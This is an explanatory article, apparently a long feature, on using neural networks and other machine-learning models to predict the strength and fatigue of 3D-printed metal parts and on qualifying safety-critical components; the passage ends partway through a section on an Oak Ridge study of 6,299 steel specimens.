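# Machine learning for predicting the properties of manufactured parts, and the assurance that critical components need

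## What do these models predict, and why does it matter for critical parts?

A process-property model predicts a property of a finished part, such as its strength, from data on how it was made. The data may be furnace temperatures, rolling speeds, laser settings, or camera images taken during production. Engineers have long built such models from the equations of heat flow and metallurgy. Many now use machine learning instead, in which a program fits a formula that links the production data from past parts to their measured properties.

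The motive for using these models is mostly the cost of testing. Before a manufacturer may use a new metal, or a new way of shaping one, in a part that lives depend on, it usually has to break hundreds or thousands of specimens. In June 2026 America Makes, a US institute that brings government and industry together on 3D printing, announced the winners of a $2 million defence project on one printed stainless steel. The winners are to use machine learning to choose the most informative tests and so "safely reduce physical testing". It is still unsettled how far testing can be reduced for a part whose failure would kill someone.

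### From laser settings to service load

Aviation uses laser powder bed fusion more than any other kind of metal 3D printing, and most of the published research concerns it, according to the *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026), a plan by specialists from US agencies, aircraft makers and universities. The printer spreads a layer of metal powder a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. A laser then traces one slice of the part, melting the powder and a little of the solid metal beneath it, so that the new slice fuses to the last. The platform drops and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

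US Air Force maintainers have fitted a titanium bracket from such a printer in the cockpit of an operational F-22 fighter, as Mobility Engineering reported in *The F-22 Raptor Gets Its First Metallic 3D-Printed Part*. To print a similar bracket in Ti-6Al-4V, a common aerospace titanium alloy with about 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium, the operator chooses the laser's power P, its speed v, the spacing h between neighbouring tracks and the layer thickness t. Engineers often combine the four into the energy delivered per unit volume, P/(v × h × t). Too little energy leaves ragged gaps where powder didn't melt, and too much boils the metal, trapping bubbles as it solidifies.

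*Joint Metal Additive Database Definition (JMADD)* (Tay, 2024) describes a US programme to test printed Ti-6Al-4V for aircraft use. After printing, technicians heated every specimen to 700 °C to relieve internal stress, squeezed it in hot gas at 815 °C and about 200 megapascals (MPa) to close pores, and then machined the surface. A later update with the same title from the National Institute for Aviation Research (NIAR, 2025), which runs the programme, reports that under a microscope the resulting metal consists of plates 2 to 3 micrometres wide and 8 to 10 long, inside older grains some 40 to 50 micrometres across.

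This microstructure largely determines the properties. Metal deforms when planes of atoms slip past each other. Fine plates obstruct this slipping and so raise strength, while pores concentrate stress and give cracks a place to start. The last link is performance, which is how the bracket behaves in service and also depends on its shape, bolt holes and vibration. A bracket made of strong metal can still break if a sharp corner multiplies the stress at one point, so a correct prediction of strength isn't enough to show that the bracket will hold.

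Physics-based simulations follow this chain link by link, and they have improved quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public prediction tests called AM Bench. In 2018 ten research groups tried to predict the width, depth and length of the pool of molten metal that a laser makes on a bare plate, and none came close. Modellers had largely solved that problem by 2022, and simulations published in 2025 closely matched the measured sizes and shapes of the grains, according to NIST's *New AM Bench Focus on Higher Technology Readiness Level Applications*. The 2028 round will include a jet-engine part with seven vanes. Machine-learning models often skip the middle links and predict a property directly from process records, which makes them fast but leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to check.

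Properties are also harder to predict in printed parts than in parts made by older methods. A rolled plate starts as one slab, and all of it passes through the same furnace and rollers. Two spots a few centimetres apart have nearly the same history, so a coupon (a small test specimen) from one corner is good evidence about the rest. In a printed bracket, every spot has its own heat history. Loose powder conducts heat badly, so a thin arm with powder on both sides tends to stay hot longer than a thick foot, which drains its heat into the platform below. The laser also returns to the same place sooner when its tracks are short. Glaessgen and colleagues point out that microstructure, composition and properties can all vary through a part as a result. Later heat treatment evens out some of this variation, but a manufacturer cannot assume that it removes all of it.

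### What the tests measure

Three of the common properties come from a single tensile test, in which a machine grips a coupon and pulls it until it breaks. Yield strength is the stress (force divided by cross-section) at which the metal no longer springs back fully. The change is gradual, so by convention engineers measure it at 0.2% permanent stretch. Keeping the stress below this value prevents the bracket from bending permanently. Ultimate tensile strength is the highest stress the coupon bears, and designers use it to rule out fracture under a single overload. Elongation is how far the coupon has stretched at fracture, as a percentage of its original length. A metal with high elongation deforms visibly and spreads the load around a bolt hole before it breaks, while one with low elongation is brittle and snaps. For the first 262 tension specimens in JMADD, Tay gives averages of about 1,005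 MPa for yield strength, 1,091 MPa for ultimate strength and 14% for elongation.

Hardness is resistance to a small dent. A tester presses a hard point into the surface and measures how deep it goes. The result is directly relevant to wear and denting, but the test is useful mainly because it gives a rough indication of strength and leaves the part almost intact.

Fatigue life is the number of load cycles a part survives before it breaks. The other tests cannot rule out fatigue failure, because repeated loads far below the yield strength can start a crack and lengthen it a little with each cycle. NIAR pushed and pulled printed coupons with equal force, at peak stresses well under the yield strength. At about 710 MPa, the shortest-lived coupon broke after 57,000 cycles. At 655 MPa the shortest life was 479,000 cycles, and at 600 MPa every coupon survived ten million. The 8% cut in stress from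 710 to 655 MPa lengthened the minimum life about eightfold. This sensitivity makes fatigue life hard to predict, because a small error in the local stress becomes a large error in the number of cycles.

The properties also depend on different features of the metal. Gaps caused by too little laser energy can sharply reduce elongation while barely changing yield strength. A single pore in a bad place may be enough to start a fatigue crack. In the first round of JMADD, 47% of the failures in the long-life fatigue tests started inside the metal, compared with 15% in the short-life tests at higher strain, even though technicians had pressed every specimen to close its pores. Success at predicting tensile strength is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work for fatigue.

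### Critical components, and what it costs to test for them

A component is critical if its failure could kill people or destroy the system it belongs to. Aircraft engineers work out how a part could fail and what would happen in each case, then rank the part by those consequences, regardless of its size or how hard it is to make. The same titanium bracket could be critical at the hinge of a control surface but harmless under a trim panel. An industry standard, ASTM F3572-22, has four classes, from high consequence to none, according to the US Aerospace Industries Association's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025).

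The class of a part greatly affects the work of qualifying it. A US Navy depot qualified, produced and certified three printed metal fittings in less than six months, which its team leader described to Naval Aviation News (2026) as the fastest such effort in Naval Air Systems Command. The fittings were not flight-critical, according to 3Dnatives (2026). For critical parts, the length of service adds another problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Statistical and Data-Driven Methods for Additive Manufacturing Qualification* (2024), Mark Benedict of the Air Force Research Laboratory compared a spacecraft thruster with the airframe of a B-52 bomber. The thruster may serve for only ten hours, so engineers can test one for its whole life. The airframe must last for decades, and Benedict said the Air Force has to rely on models as well as testing to show that it will.

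JMADD provides first-hand figures for testing one alloy on one model of printer. Tay puts its funding at $4.24 million over four years, from October 2020 to October 2024. The first round called for about 1,733 specimens, with powder from three suppliers and printers at three sites. The second round repeated the whole set, partly with reused powder. The funding comes to roughly $1,200 a specimen across both rounds, although it also paid for preliminary studies and a framework that later programmes can reuse. The schedule slipped, and in May 2025 NIAR was still running fatigue tests and marked its proposed design allowables, the strength values that designers may rely on, as not final.

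Glaessgen and colleagues give a lower figure for the data on one material and process, more than $1 million and 18 months, but their source is JMADD, which has since cost about four times as much. NIST's 2014 page *Qualification for Additive Manufacturing Materials, Processes, and Parts* says that a full qualification takes many thousands of tests, millions of dollars and 5 to 15 years, and that even a minor change in the process means repeating it. In the sequence that NIAR lays out, a producer that has tested coupons for the material still tests coupons for the particular part, then a first complete part, and then more coupons with each production lot.

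All this effort yields only indirect evidence about the bracket that flies, because nobody can pull that bracket apart and then install it. Manufacturers instead print witness coupons beside the part in the same build and break those. But a witness coupon is usually a simple bar, and the metal in a thin arm of the bracket may have cooled quite differently. Glaessgen and colleagues call coupon tests "of little value" where the coupons do not represent the component. Another option is to destroy whole parts. Benedict described a mission-critical printed part for a fighter aircraft that the Air Force accepted after testing many copies to failure. Such tests give more direct evidence, but they are slow and do not show whether the next copy is the same. Sensor records come from the part that will fly, but they do not measure its strength. A process-property model would have to predict the strength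 from those records.

### Neural networks and two kinds of uncertainty

Many of these models are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes a list of numbers x (for the bracket, perhaps the laser power, the speed and the position on the platform), combines them in several layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output f(x, w), where w stands for the weights. The output might be a tensile strength in megapascals.

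During training, a program adjusts the network's weights w step by step to reduce the average squared error between the network's outputs and the measured strengths y of the coupons in the training data, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))². A network with enough weights can reproduce its training data almost perfectly, including random variation, so a small error on those coupons is weak evidence that it will predict the strength of others well. Developers therefore hold back other coupons as test data and measure the error on them after training.

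A good result on test data holds only for conditions like those in the data. If the developers drew all their coupons from thick bars on one printer, the test doesn't show how well the model predicts the properties of a thin arm, or of a part from a second printer with a weaker laser. A difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift, and it can come from the machine, the powder, the shape or the alloy. The network still returns a number, which may look as plausible as the others. At the National Academies workshop, Aaron Stebner of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that papers on machine learning in 3D printing should document the cases outside the training data, where the authors do not expect their model to work.

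Suppose a network predicts 1,090 MPa for the foot of the bracket. There are two reasons to doubt the figure. One is natural scatter, or aleatory uncertainty, which means that nominally identical coupons break at different stresses. In Tay's 262 tension specimens, which came from 23 builds and three print directions, the standard deviation of ultimate strength was about 30 MPa. Testing more coupons would describe that spread better but would not shrink it. The other is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. If the coupons were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be the standard deviation divided by √n, or 10 MPa after nine coupons and 2 MPa after 262. They are not quite independent, however. NIAR found that builds from the same powder lot differed in average strength by more than chance would explain, in all three lots it compared. Coupons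 from one build share whatever was peculiar to that build, so 262 coupons from 23 builds contain less information than 262 coupons from 262 builds.

In a common form of the mathematics, the variance of a prediction is the sum of two terms:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var(E[y | x, w])

Both outer operations are over the sets of weights that remain plausible after training. The first term is the scatter that would persist even if we knew the right weights. The second is how much the predicted average strength varies between plausible networks, and it should grow when the bracket is unlike anything in the training data.

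How much of the variation a model can predict depends on what the manufacturer records. Tay found that builds from two of the powder lots were stronger than the rest. Those lots contained 0.18 to 0.19% oxygen, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% in the others, and more nitrogen and carbon, all within specification. Tay suggests that the chemistry could explain the extra strength. A model with data on powder chemistry could predict part of this difference, which would otherwise be treated as scatter.

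For a critical part, scatter and lack of knowledge call for different remedies. A designer can allow for known scatter by assuming a lower strength. When the error comes from lack of knowledge, nobody yet knows how large it is, so the designer cannot set a margin for it. The safe course is then to test more or to leave the prediction out of the decision.

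## How does a neural network predict a property from process data?

A network's accuracy depends first on its inputs. Developers have used machine settings, temperature histories and microstructure images, and some also build a physical law into the model. Measured coupons are scarce in all these cases.

### Machine settings

The simplest models start from a table in which each row lists one coupon's laser power P, scan speed v, hatch spacing h (the distance between tracks) and layer thickness t. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Prognostication of Tensile Strength in 316L Stainless Steel*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed a common stainless steel using 54 combinations of these settings. They trained a model on 42 combinations and tested it on the other 12.

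Two rows from Gao and colleagues show how much information engineers lose when they reduce the four settings to the energy density, P/(v × h × t):

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power P | 100 W | 200 W |
| Scan speed v | 600 mm/s | 1,000 mm/s |
| Hatch spacing h | 0.10 mm | 0.12 mm |
| Layer thickness t | 0.03 mm | 0.03 mm |
| Energy density P/(v × h × t) | 55.6 J/mm³ | 55.6 J/mm³ |
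| Energy per length of track P/v | 0.17 J/mm | 0.20 J/mm |
| Measured tensile strength | 554 MPa | 598 MPa |

Both settings have the same energy density, but setting B produces steel that is 44 MPa stronger. The formula gives an average over the volume of the part. Bringing the tracks closer together raises that average, as a stronger laser does, but doesn't make a single pass melt any deeper. Under setting B, each millimetre of track receives 20% more energy, and the faster pass leaves less time for heat to spread into the surrounding metal. Gao and colleagues found that at 100 W the melt was too cool to flow well, leaving irregular pores unfilled.

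The formula also leaves out the width of the laser spot. In *Deep Learning-Driven Prediction of Mechanical Properties of 316L Stainless Steel*, Zhang, Mativenga and colleagues (2024) measured 689 MPa for the same grade of steel at 57.6 J/mm³. Their printer's laser spot was nearly twice as wide, though the printer differed in other ways too.

A toy network can show how four settings become a strength. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Before that, a program rescales every setting so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled power, speed, spacing and thickness p, s, d and l. One neuron then computes

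a = max(0, 0.15 + 0.4s + 0.2d + 0.2l − 1.2p)

and the network's output is 0.95 − a. On the output scale, 0 stands for the weakest steel in the published table (115.5 MPa) and 1 for the strongest (654 MPa). The weights here are hand-picked to fit the measurements roughly. For setting A all four rescaled inputs are 0, so a is 0.15 and the output is 0.80, which converts to 546 MPa. For setting B, p is 0.5, s is 1, d is 0.5 and l is 0. That makes a equal to 0.05 and the output 0.90, or 600 MPa.

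The neuron in effect computes a shortfall in melting, which grows with speed, spacing and thickness and shrinks with power. Once the power is high enough, the maximum function holds the shortfall at zero and the predicted strength levels off, which a plain weighted sum could not do. The real steel behaves similarly, with every strength in the table between 595 and 654 MPa at 200 W and above. In a real network, training finds the weights by reducing a loss L, usually the mean squared error. At each step, a program works out how L changes with each weight w and sets w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η controls the size of the step. It repeats this until the error on held-back data stops falling, or for a fixed number of rounds.

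Gao and colleagues trained a much larger model. Its three convolutional layers slide small sets of weights along the input, and a later layer condenses the settings into 16 numbers. A random forest then predicts the strength from those numbers by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. The network's loss is the mean squared error.

It is hard to say how accurate this model is. Papers in this field usually report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the average:

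R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Gao and colleagues report that adding the forest raised R² from 0.25 to 0.96 while the mean squared error fell by only 3%. Both figures cannot be true of the same 12 test results, because the variation in those results is fixed and 1 − R² must fall by the same percentage as the squared error. They also report that adding density and hardness as inputs made the predictions worse, because R² dropped to 0.71, but their figures show that the mean squared error fell by 77%.

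The published table gives a layer thickness of 0.03 mm for all 42 rows, but the last 15 rows repeat the settings of the first 15 with different strengths, so their layers were probably 0.05 mm thick. If so, the 12 combinations missing from the table, apparently the test set, all used 200 or 300 W. Strength varies little at those powers, so predicting 624 MPa every time would be off by only 11 MPa on average for the 24 strengths listed there. By comparison, the model's reported average error converts to about 19 MPa, if the scaling ran from the weakest to the strongest steel in the table.

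Small tables like this one are normal. *Integrating Wide and Deep Neural Networks with Squeeze-and-Excitation Blocks* (Parvaresh, Adesunkanmi and Alaeddini, 2025) lists the datasets used in more than a dozen studies, mostly of printed plastics. Most of the datasets had fewer than 130 records, and several had 27. *MechProNet* (2022) is an exception, with about 1,600 records from the literature on printed metals.

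### Neural networks against decision trees

A small table of process data does not necessarily require a neural network. A decision tree groups the training coupons by a series of tests on their settings, such as whether the power is above 150 W, and predicts a new part's strength as the average for the group that matches its settings. A single tree is unstable, so developers combine many into an ensemble. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different random parts of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining error. Koltsakidis, Tzimtzimis and Tzetzis (2026) review the work on plastics in *Machine Learning for Predicting Mechanical Properties of 3D-Printed Polymers from Process Parameters* and conclude that these ensembles usually offer an excellent balance of accuracy, robustness and computing requirements on such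 tables.

*Predicting Stress-strain Behaviors of Additively Manufactured Materials* (Duan and Wu, 2026) compares models that predict the yield point of two printed metals and two printed plastics from two process settings per material. For the stress at yield, the average error was 13.6% with a neural network, 9.2% with XGBoost (a popular form of gradient boosting), and 7.7% with a polynomial fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. For the strain (the relative stretch) at yield, the neural network's error was 316%, compared with 7.8% for XGBoost and 5.5% for the polynomial. The models were trained on only five to eight coupons at a time, far too few to determine a neural network's weights.

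Tree-based methods do not always beat neural networks either. Gao and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of seven methods for predicting the density of printed 316L steel, in which gradient boosting came first, a neural network second and a random forest third. The ranking also depends on the type of output. When Duan and Wu predicted the whole stress-strain curve, the polynomial's average error rose to 40.6%, compared with 18.9% for a plain neural network. So for one property and a few dozen rows of data, neural networks have no general advantage over trees, and a simple polynomial can beat both. However, a tree's prediction stays flat beyond the range of its training data, so a random forest can never predict a strength lower than that of the weakest coupon in its training set.

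Pre-trained models might do better on process data, because a model already trained on a vast number of other tables, or on the text of the metallurgical literature, would not have to learn from 42 rows alone. Gao and colleagues, like Duan and Wu, trained all of their models from scratch, so their comparisons do not show whether pre-trained tabular or language models now do so.

### Temperature histories

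Printer settings usually stay the same throughout a build, so a model that uses only these settings predicts one strength for a whole titanium bracket, even though its thin arm and thick foot cool differently. A model that uses the temperature at each point over time can predict different strengths for the arm and the foot.

*Mechanistic data-driven prediction of as-built mechanical properties in metal additive manufacturing* (Xie, Bennett, Saha et al., 2021) applies this approach to thin walls of Inconel 718, a nickel alloy for hot engine parts. The walls were made by directed energy deposition, a kind of 3D printing in which a nozzle feeds metal powder into a pool of metal melted by a laser. Each point in the wall heats up again whenever the laser passes over it to add another layer, so its temperature record shows rapid spikes on top of a slow decline.

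Xie and colleagues separated the fast and slow changes with a wavelet transform. A wavelet ψ is a short ripple that dies away at both ends. The transform slides the ripple along the temperature record T and computes, for each time b and each duration a, how closely the record matches a ripple of that duration:

W(a, b) = (1/√a) ∫ T(s) ψ((s − b)/a) ds

The result is a kind of picture with time on one axis and duration on the other. The values at short durations show the spikes from single laser passes, and those at long durations show the gradual cooling.

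A convolutional neural network then converts this information into the tensile properties at that point. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Because each filter reuses the same weights everywhere, the network has far fewer weights to fit than one that connects every value to every neuron, which helps when coupons are few. *A Data-Driven Framework for Direct Local Tensile Property Prediction*, an Oak Ridge study of printed steel, reports that Xie and colleagues obtained the strengths for training from tensile specimens cut from the walls. They also identified which temperature ranges and frequencies affected the predictions most. After comparing their method with other kinds of machine learning, they call its accuracy "reasonably good" for a small and noisy set of measurements.

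In a closely related study that Bennett also co-authored, *Data-driven analysis of thermal simulations, microstructure and mechanical properties of Inconel 718*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) printed walls 80 or 120 mm long, pausing for five seconds after each layer on some of the longer ones. They printed three walls of each kind and cut 9 or 12 small coupons from each wall, 99 in all. An infrared camera recorded the temperatures but underestimated the temperature of molten metal, which gives off less radiation than solid metal at the same temperature. Its readings never reached the melting range, even directly under the laser. Fang and colleagues therefore used the camera to calibrate a simulation and gave the simulated temperatures to the network.

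The input was a list of 1,000 temperatures at intervals of 1.2 seconds. Three convolutional layers and three ordinary layers turned this list into one number, the ultimate tensile strength at that point, and the loss was again the mean squared error. R² was 0.96 on the training data but 0.65 on the 30% of the data held back for testing. An R² of 0.65 means the typical error is about 60% of the natural spread in strength. This score is probably too high, because Fang and colleagues used the same test data to decide when to stop training. The simulation also covered three kinds of wall, so the network had only about 33 different temperature histories to learn from.

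The temperature history did contain useful information, however. When Fang and colleagues fitted a straight line to cooling rate and strength, its R² was only 0.32, even on the data used for the fit. Within a single wall, cooling rate was almost useless for predicting strength. Their examination of the network's inner layers showed that it responded to the whole temperature record, not only to the moment of solidification. This makes physical sense because the tiny particles that strengthen Inconel 718 form at roughly 600 to 900 °C, long after the metal has solidified.

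### Images of the microstructure

An image model works from a later stage, the microstructure that the heat has produced. In *Machine learning of microstructure–property relationships in materials*, Whitman and Latypov (2025) tested whether networks trained on ordinary pictures could also describe metals. They used vision transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The three families they tried, CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, turn any picture into a list of at least several hundred numbers.

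Whitman and Latypov's larger test used 5,900 simulated three-dimensional blocks, each a mixture of two substances, one 50 times stiffer than the other. An earlier simulation had computed each block's stiffness. They took three slices through each block, at right angles to one another, and ran them through a transformer whose weights they left unchanged. They condensed the output to a few dozen numbers, then fitted a quadratic formula to predict the block's stiffness from these numbers. They used about 4,250 blocks for fitting and 590 for the final test.

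The best transformer had an average error of 25.1%, slightly worse than the 24.1% from an older statistical description, which records how often two points separated by a given distance and direction both lie in the stiff material. Pre-training on ordinary images therefore saved the work of designing a special network but did not improve accuracy. The test had no measurement noise, so errors this large must come from the limits of the formula and from what three slices leave out.

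Much less data is available for real metal. For a second test, on the hardness of nickel and cobalt alloys, Whitman and Latypov collected 149 micrographs from 19 papers. The number of pictures can also overstate the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network on micrographs of printed 316L steel and reported an R² of 0.96 for tensile strength. Their 1,200 pictures came from only 12 combinations of power and speed, and every picture from one combination was labelled with the same average strength. They tested on a random fifth of the pictures, so the test pictures showed the same 12 kinds of steel as the training pictures. A network could score well by recognising which of the 12 a picture came from, without learning any general rule that links pores or melt pools to strength. Zhang and colleagues also describe training runs that left out one kind of steel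 at a time, which is a much harder test, but the reported R² comes from the randomly chosen test pictures.

Calvat, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Material Spatial Intelligence for Discovery of Governing Microstructural Features*, used two richer kinds of image: maps of the crystal orientation in each grain, and maps of how the metal had deformed locally under load. Convolutional networks condensed small regions of both maps, and another network used the results to predict six properties, including yield strength, ductility and fatigue strength. To find out which features mattered, they altered the maps, for instance by erasing certain crystal boundaries, and recorded how the predictions changed. Large grains lowered the predicted fatigue strength relative to the yield strength, which agrees with earlier experiments. Calvat and colleagues also mapped predicted strength within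 a single sample. Nobody has checked these strength maps against measurements of each small region, because the conventional tests that supplied the training values measure a whole coupon.

All these methods have a practical limit, because a technician usually has to cut the metal and polish the cut surface to photograph its grains. An image model can therefore extract more information from a witness coupon, but it cannot be used to inspect the inside of the bracket that will fly.

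### Predicting the microstructure itself

If a model could predict a part's microstructure from process data, nobody would need to cut the part to examine it. The predicted microstructure would also provide an intermediate check, which is missing when a model predicts strength directly.

A simple formula can predict the fineness of the crystals fairly well. Molten metal often solidifies as dendrites, crystals shaped like fir trees, and the metal is generally stronger when they are closer together. Fang and colleagues used seven micrographs to fit the spacing in micrometres as 23.02 − 0.37 × (cooling rate in kelvin per second), with an R² of 0.85. The line is useful only near the rates they measured, because it gives a spacing of zero at 62 kelvin per second. Solidification theory gives a formula without that defect, in which the spacing is proportional to G^(−1/2) × V^(−1/4), where G is how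 steeply the temperature changes with distance and V is the speed at which the solid grows. Fang and colleagues had to fit only one constant to use this formula, but a version with an extra constant matched their seven points more closely.

Neural networks have been used for longer to predict phases, the distinct kinds of crystal that make up an alloy. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cetinel and colleagues used a small network in 2002 to predict the share of each constituent in quenched steel bars from the bar's diameter and the quenching time. Gao and colleagues cite GrainGNN, a 2024 network that predicts three-dimensional grain structure. Such networks are useful mainly because they are fast, since physics-based simulations can already match measured grains closely.

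Developers have put much of their effort into pores. One approach predicts the density of the whole part from the machine settings. That gives the total volume of the pores but not their size or position, which matter most for fatigue. The other approach detects pores, or the conditions that create them, in sensor data from the build. *Selected applications of artificial intelligence and machine learning in metal additive manufacturing* (Rosen and Liu, 2026) cites convolutional networks that identified several kinds of pore and other faults with more than 90% accuracy. Here the output is a category, such as "pore" or "no pore", and the usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct category.

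An accuracy above 90% can mean little when pores are rare. If 1% of locations contain a pore, a program that always predicts "no pore" is right 99% of the time. For a critical part, the share of dangerous pores that the network misses is a more useful measure. Rosen and Liu also point out that the sensors respond to pores only indirectly, that labelled examples are scarce, and that networks have trouble with new machines and materials. Some developers try to solve this last problem with transfer learning (retraining a model on a little new data). Their review describes X-ray scanning as an effective way to inspect finished parts, but too slow and expensive to use on every one.

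### Building in physical laws

A network trained only on data can predict behaviour that real metal does not show. One of Duan and Wu's networks predicted a flat stretch at the start of a titanium stress–strain curve, where the stress in a real coupon rises steeply. Physics-informed networks also use known physical laws, which is meant to prevent such errors and reduce the number of coupons needed, because the network has less to learn from the data.

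Duan and Wu predicted complete stress–strain curves for 42 coupons of Ti-6Al-4V, 28 of AlSi10Mg (a common aluminium alloy) and 25 of each of two plastics. The inputs were the printer settings and a series of strains, and the output was the stress at each strain. They used a long short-term memory network, which carries information forward from one step of a series to the next. The polynomial from their earlier comparison predicted the yield point, and two separate networks then predicted the curve on either side of it.

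Below the yield point, metals follow Hooke's law, σ = Eε, where σ is stress, E is stiffness and ε is strain. Above it, Duan and Wu used a version of Hollomon's law, σ = σ_y + K(ε − ε_y)ⁿ, which describes how metal hardens as it deforms beyond the yield stress σ_y and yield strain ε_y.

They built these laws in by two methods. One adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_data + λ × L_physics + 0.1(λ − 1)²

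L_data is the mean squared error against the measured stresses. In the elastic region, L_physics is the average of (σ − Eε)², where the network predicts both σ and E, so it grows as the predictions deviate from Hooke's law. Training also adjusts λ, the weight on L_physics. The last term keeps λ near 1, since otherwise training could reduce the loss by shrinking λ without bringing the predictions closer to Hooke's law.

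The other method changes the structure of the network so that it predicts only E, or K and n. A fixed final step inserts these values into the law to compute the stress. The loss is then just the error against the measured stresses.

Duan and Wu trained on a fifth of the coupons and tested on the rest, five times over, so that each coupon served once for training. The average errors for the metals were:

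| Model | Titanium, whole curve | Titanium, ultimate strength | Aluminium, whole curve | Aluminium, ultimate strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no physics | 17.9% | 8.8% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Split at the yield point, no physics | 15.3% | 5.6% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Split, law as a penalty | 11.6% | 5.4% | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| Split, law in the structure | 10.6% | 5.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |

Adding physics clearly improved predictions of the whole curve, but it improved predictions of titanium's ultimate strength only slightly once the model treated the two parts of the curve separately. Even the lowest error, 5.0%, would be about 55 MPa for the JMADD titanium, nearly twice the standard deviation that Tay found between coupons. The two methods had similar errors when averaged over all four materials, 11.4% with the penalty and 10.5% with the law built into the model's structure, and their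 uncertainty ranges overlap.

The public set of 42 titanium coupons contains only one coupon for each combination of settings, according to Ge, Vellore and colleagues (2026) in *Graph-Structured Hyperdimensional Computing for Data-Efficient and Explainable Process–Structure–Property Prediction*. Without repeats, it is very hard to tell how much of the error is natural scatter and how much comes from the model.

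A penalty discourages violations of the law during training, but some violation usually remains, and nothing limits how large it may be for a coupon with new settings. Putting the law in the structure makes every prediction satisfy the equation exactly, but the equation may constrain the predictions only weakly. Duan and Wu's network outputs a new value of E at every step along the curve. Because E can take whatever value σ/ε requires, the equation σ = Eε can describe almost any curve that starts from zero, and it guarantees only zero stress at zero strain. A single E for the whole elastic part would have guaranteed a straight line. Above the yield point, K and n can also change from step to step, so the law fixes only where that part of the curve begins. That starting point is the yield stress from the polynomial, which was off by 7.7% on average.

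Some of the improvement may come from giving the network an easier quantity to predict, since E changes much less along the curve than the stress does. A fixed law can also make predictions worse where it is only roughly true. In the nylon coupons, stress was not proportional to strain even at low strain, and there the penalty did slightly better than the fixed structure. These laws leave out much of what determines whether a part breaks. A coupon with a large pore can follow Hooke's law closely and still fail early. Neither method ensures that the predicted K and n are correct for a part unlike the training coupons.

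Ge and colleagues argue that physics-informed models work best when engineers know the governing equations well, or when there is enough sensor data to determine the intermediate steps. Otherwise, a poorly chosen law can bias the predictions. Their own model uses a weaker kind of knowledge. It has a fixed diagram showing which process settings can affect which features of the structure, and which of those features can affect the property. They tested the model by using it to sort tiny conductive structures, made with laser pulses, by electrical resistance. It was right 91% of the time on random splits of the data and about 90% of the time on process conditions left out of training. People who understand the process have to supply the diagram, and Ge and colleagues warn that users must re-tune the model whenever the sensors or measurement methods change.

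## How well did prediction work on 6,299 printed steel specimens?

Most of the models described so far learned from a few dozen coupons. For *A Data-Driven Framework for Direct Local Tensile Property Prediction* (2023), Luke Scime and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee, cut 6,299 small tensile specimens out of printed stainless steel. They broke each specimen and matched the result with the photographs and machine records of the spot the specimen came from.

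The work began in a programme to print the core of a small nuclear reactor. Scime, Sprayberry and colleagues wanted to certify a critical component using its own data rather than data from many identical components, as they explain in an earlier report on the same tests, *Diagnostic and Predictive Capabilities of the TCR Digital Platform* (2021).

### Five builds with deliberate faults

The team printed all the specimens on one laser powder bed fusion printer, a Concept Laser M2, from a single lot of 316L powder. Four of the five builds included conditions that the team expected to weaken the steel.

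| Build | Specimens | Main condition under study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 503 | Normal printing, as a baseline |
| 2 | 2,705 | Four different laser settings |
| 3 | 813 | Parts that overhang at 30° from vertical |
| 4 | 694 | Extra soot and a weaker flow of argon |
| 5 | 1,584 | A damaged recoater blade and too little powder on some layers |

The printed parts were thin walls and thicker blocks. After a heat treatment to relieve internal stress, technicians cut them into specimens with a test section 5 mm long. Each specimen went into its own bag with a QR code recording its position in the build. Because the specimens came from larger parts, their metal had cooled as it would in a part of that shape, unlike the metal in a witness coupon.

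The four laser settings in build 2 had the largest effect. The manufacturer's default had an energy density of about 61 J/mm³, and the setting that the team had chosen to minimize pores had 86 J/mm³. The 86 J/mm³ setting gave the strongest and most ductile steel, followed by the default. At 32 J/mm³ the laser left unmelted gaps, and total elongation was 71 percentage points lower than at the best setting. At 104 J/mm³ the laser bored deep, unstable holes in the melt that trapped gas, a fault called keyholing. This roughly halved the elongation. It also more than tripled the standard deviation, because whether a specimen contained a bad pore was now partly a matter of chance.

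Shape mattered too. Steel right next to an overhanging surface was substantially weaker than steel in the interior of the same build. Thin walls tested with their rough printed surfaces gave the lowest results in build 1, but those with machined surfaces gave the highest, above even the thick blocks, so the rough surface probably caused the low results rather than the thinness.

Two of the faults, extra soot (spattered particles that land on the powder) and layers with too little powder, did not substantially change the average tensile properties. But an average can hide a few badly weakened specimens. The test section also spans about 100 layers, which makes it hard to link a result to a fault in only a few of them. The team expected fatigue life to be more sensitive to such faults but chose tensile tests because they are much quicker.

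### From photographs to a predicted strength

The printer's built-in camera photographs every layer twice, once after melting and once after the blade has spread new powder. Software corrects the perspective and lighting so that each pixel covers 0.13 mm of the powder bed, but the camera cannot separate details closer than about 0.22 to 0.28 mm, so it misses many signs of pores. Machine logs give the oxygen level, gas flow, temperatures and time taken for each layer. A separate system records the position of the laser about 40,000 times a second.

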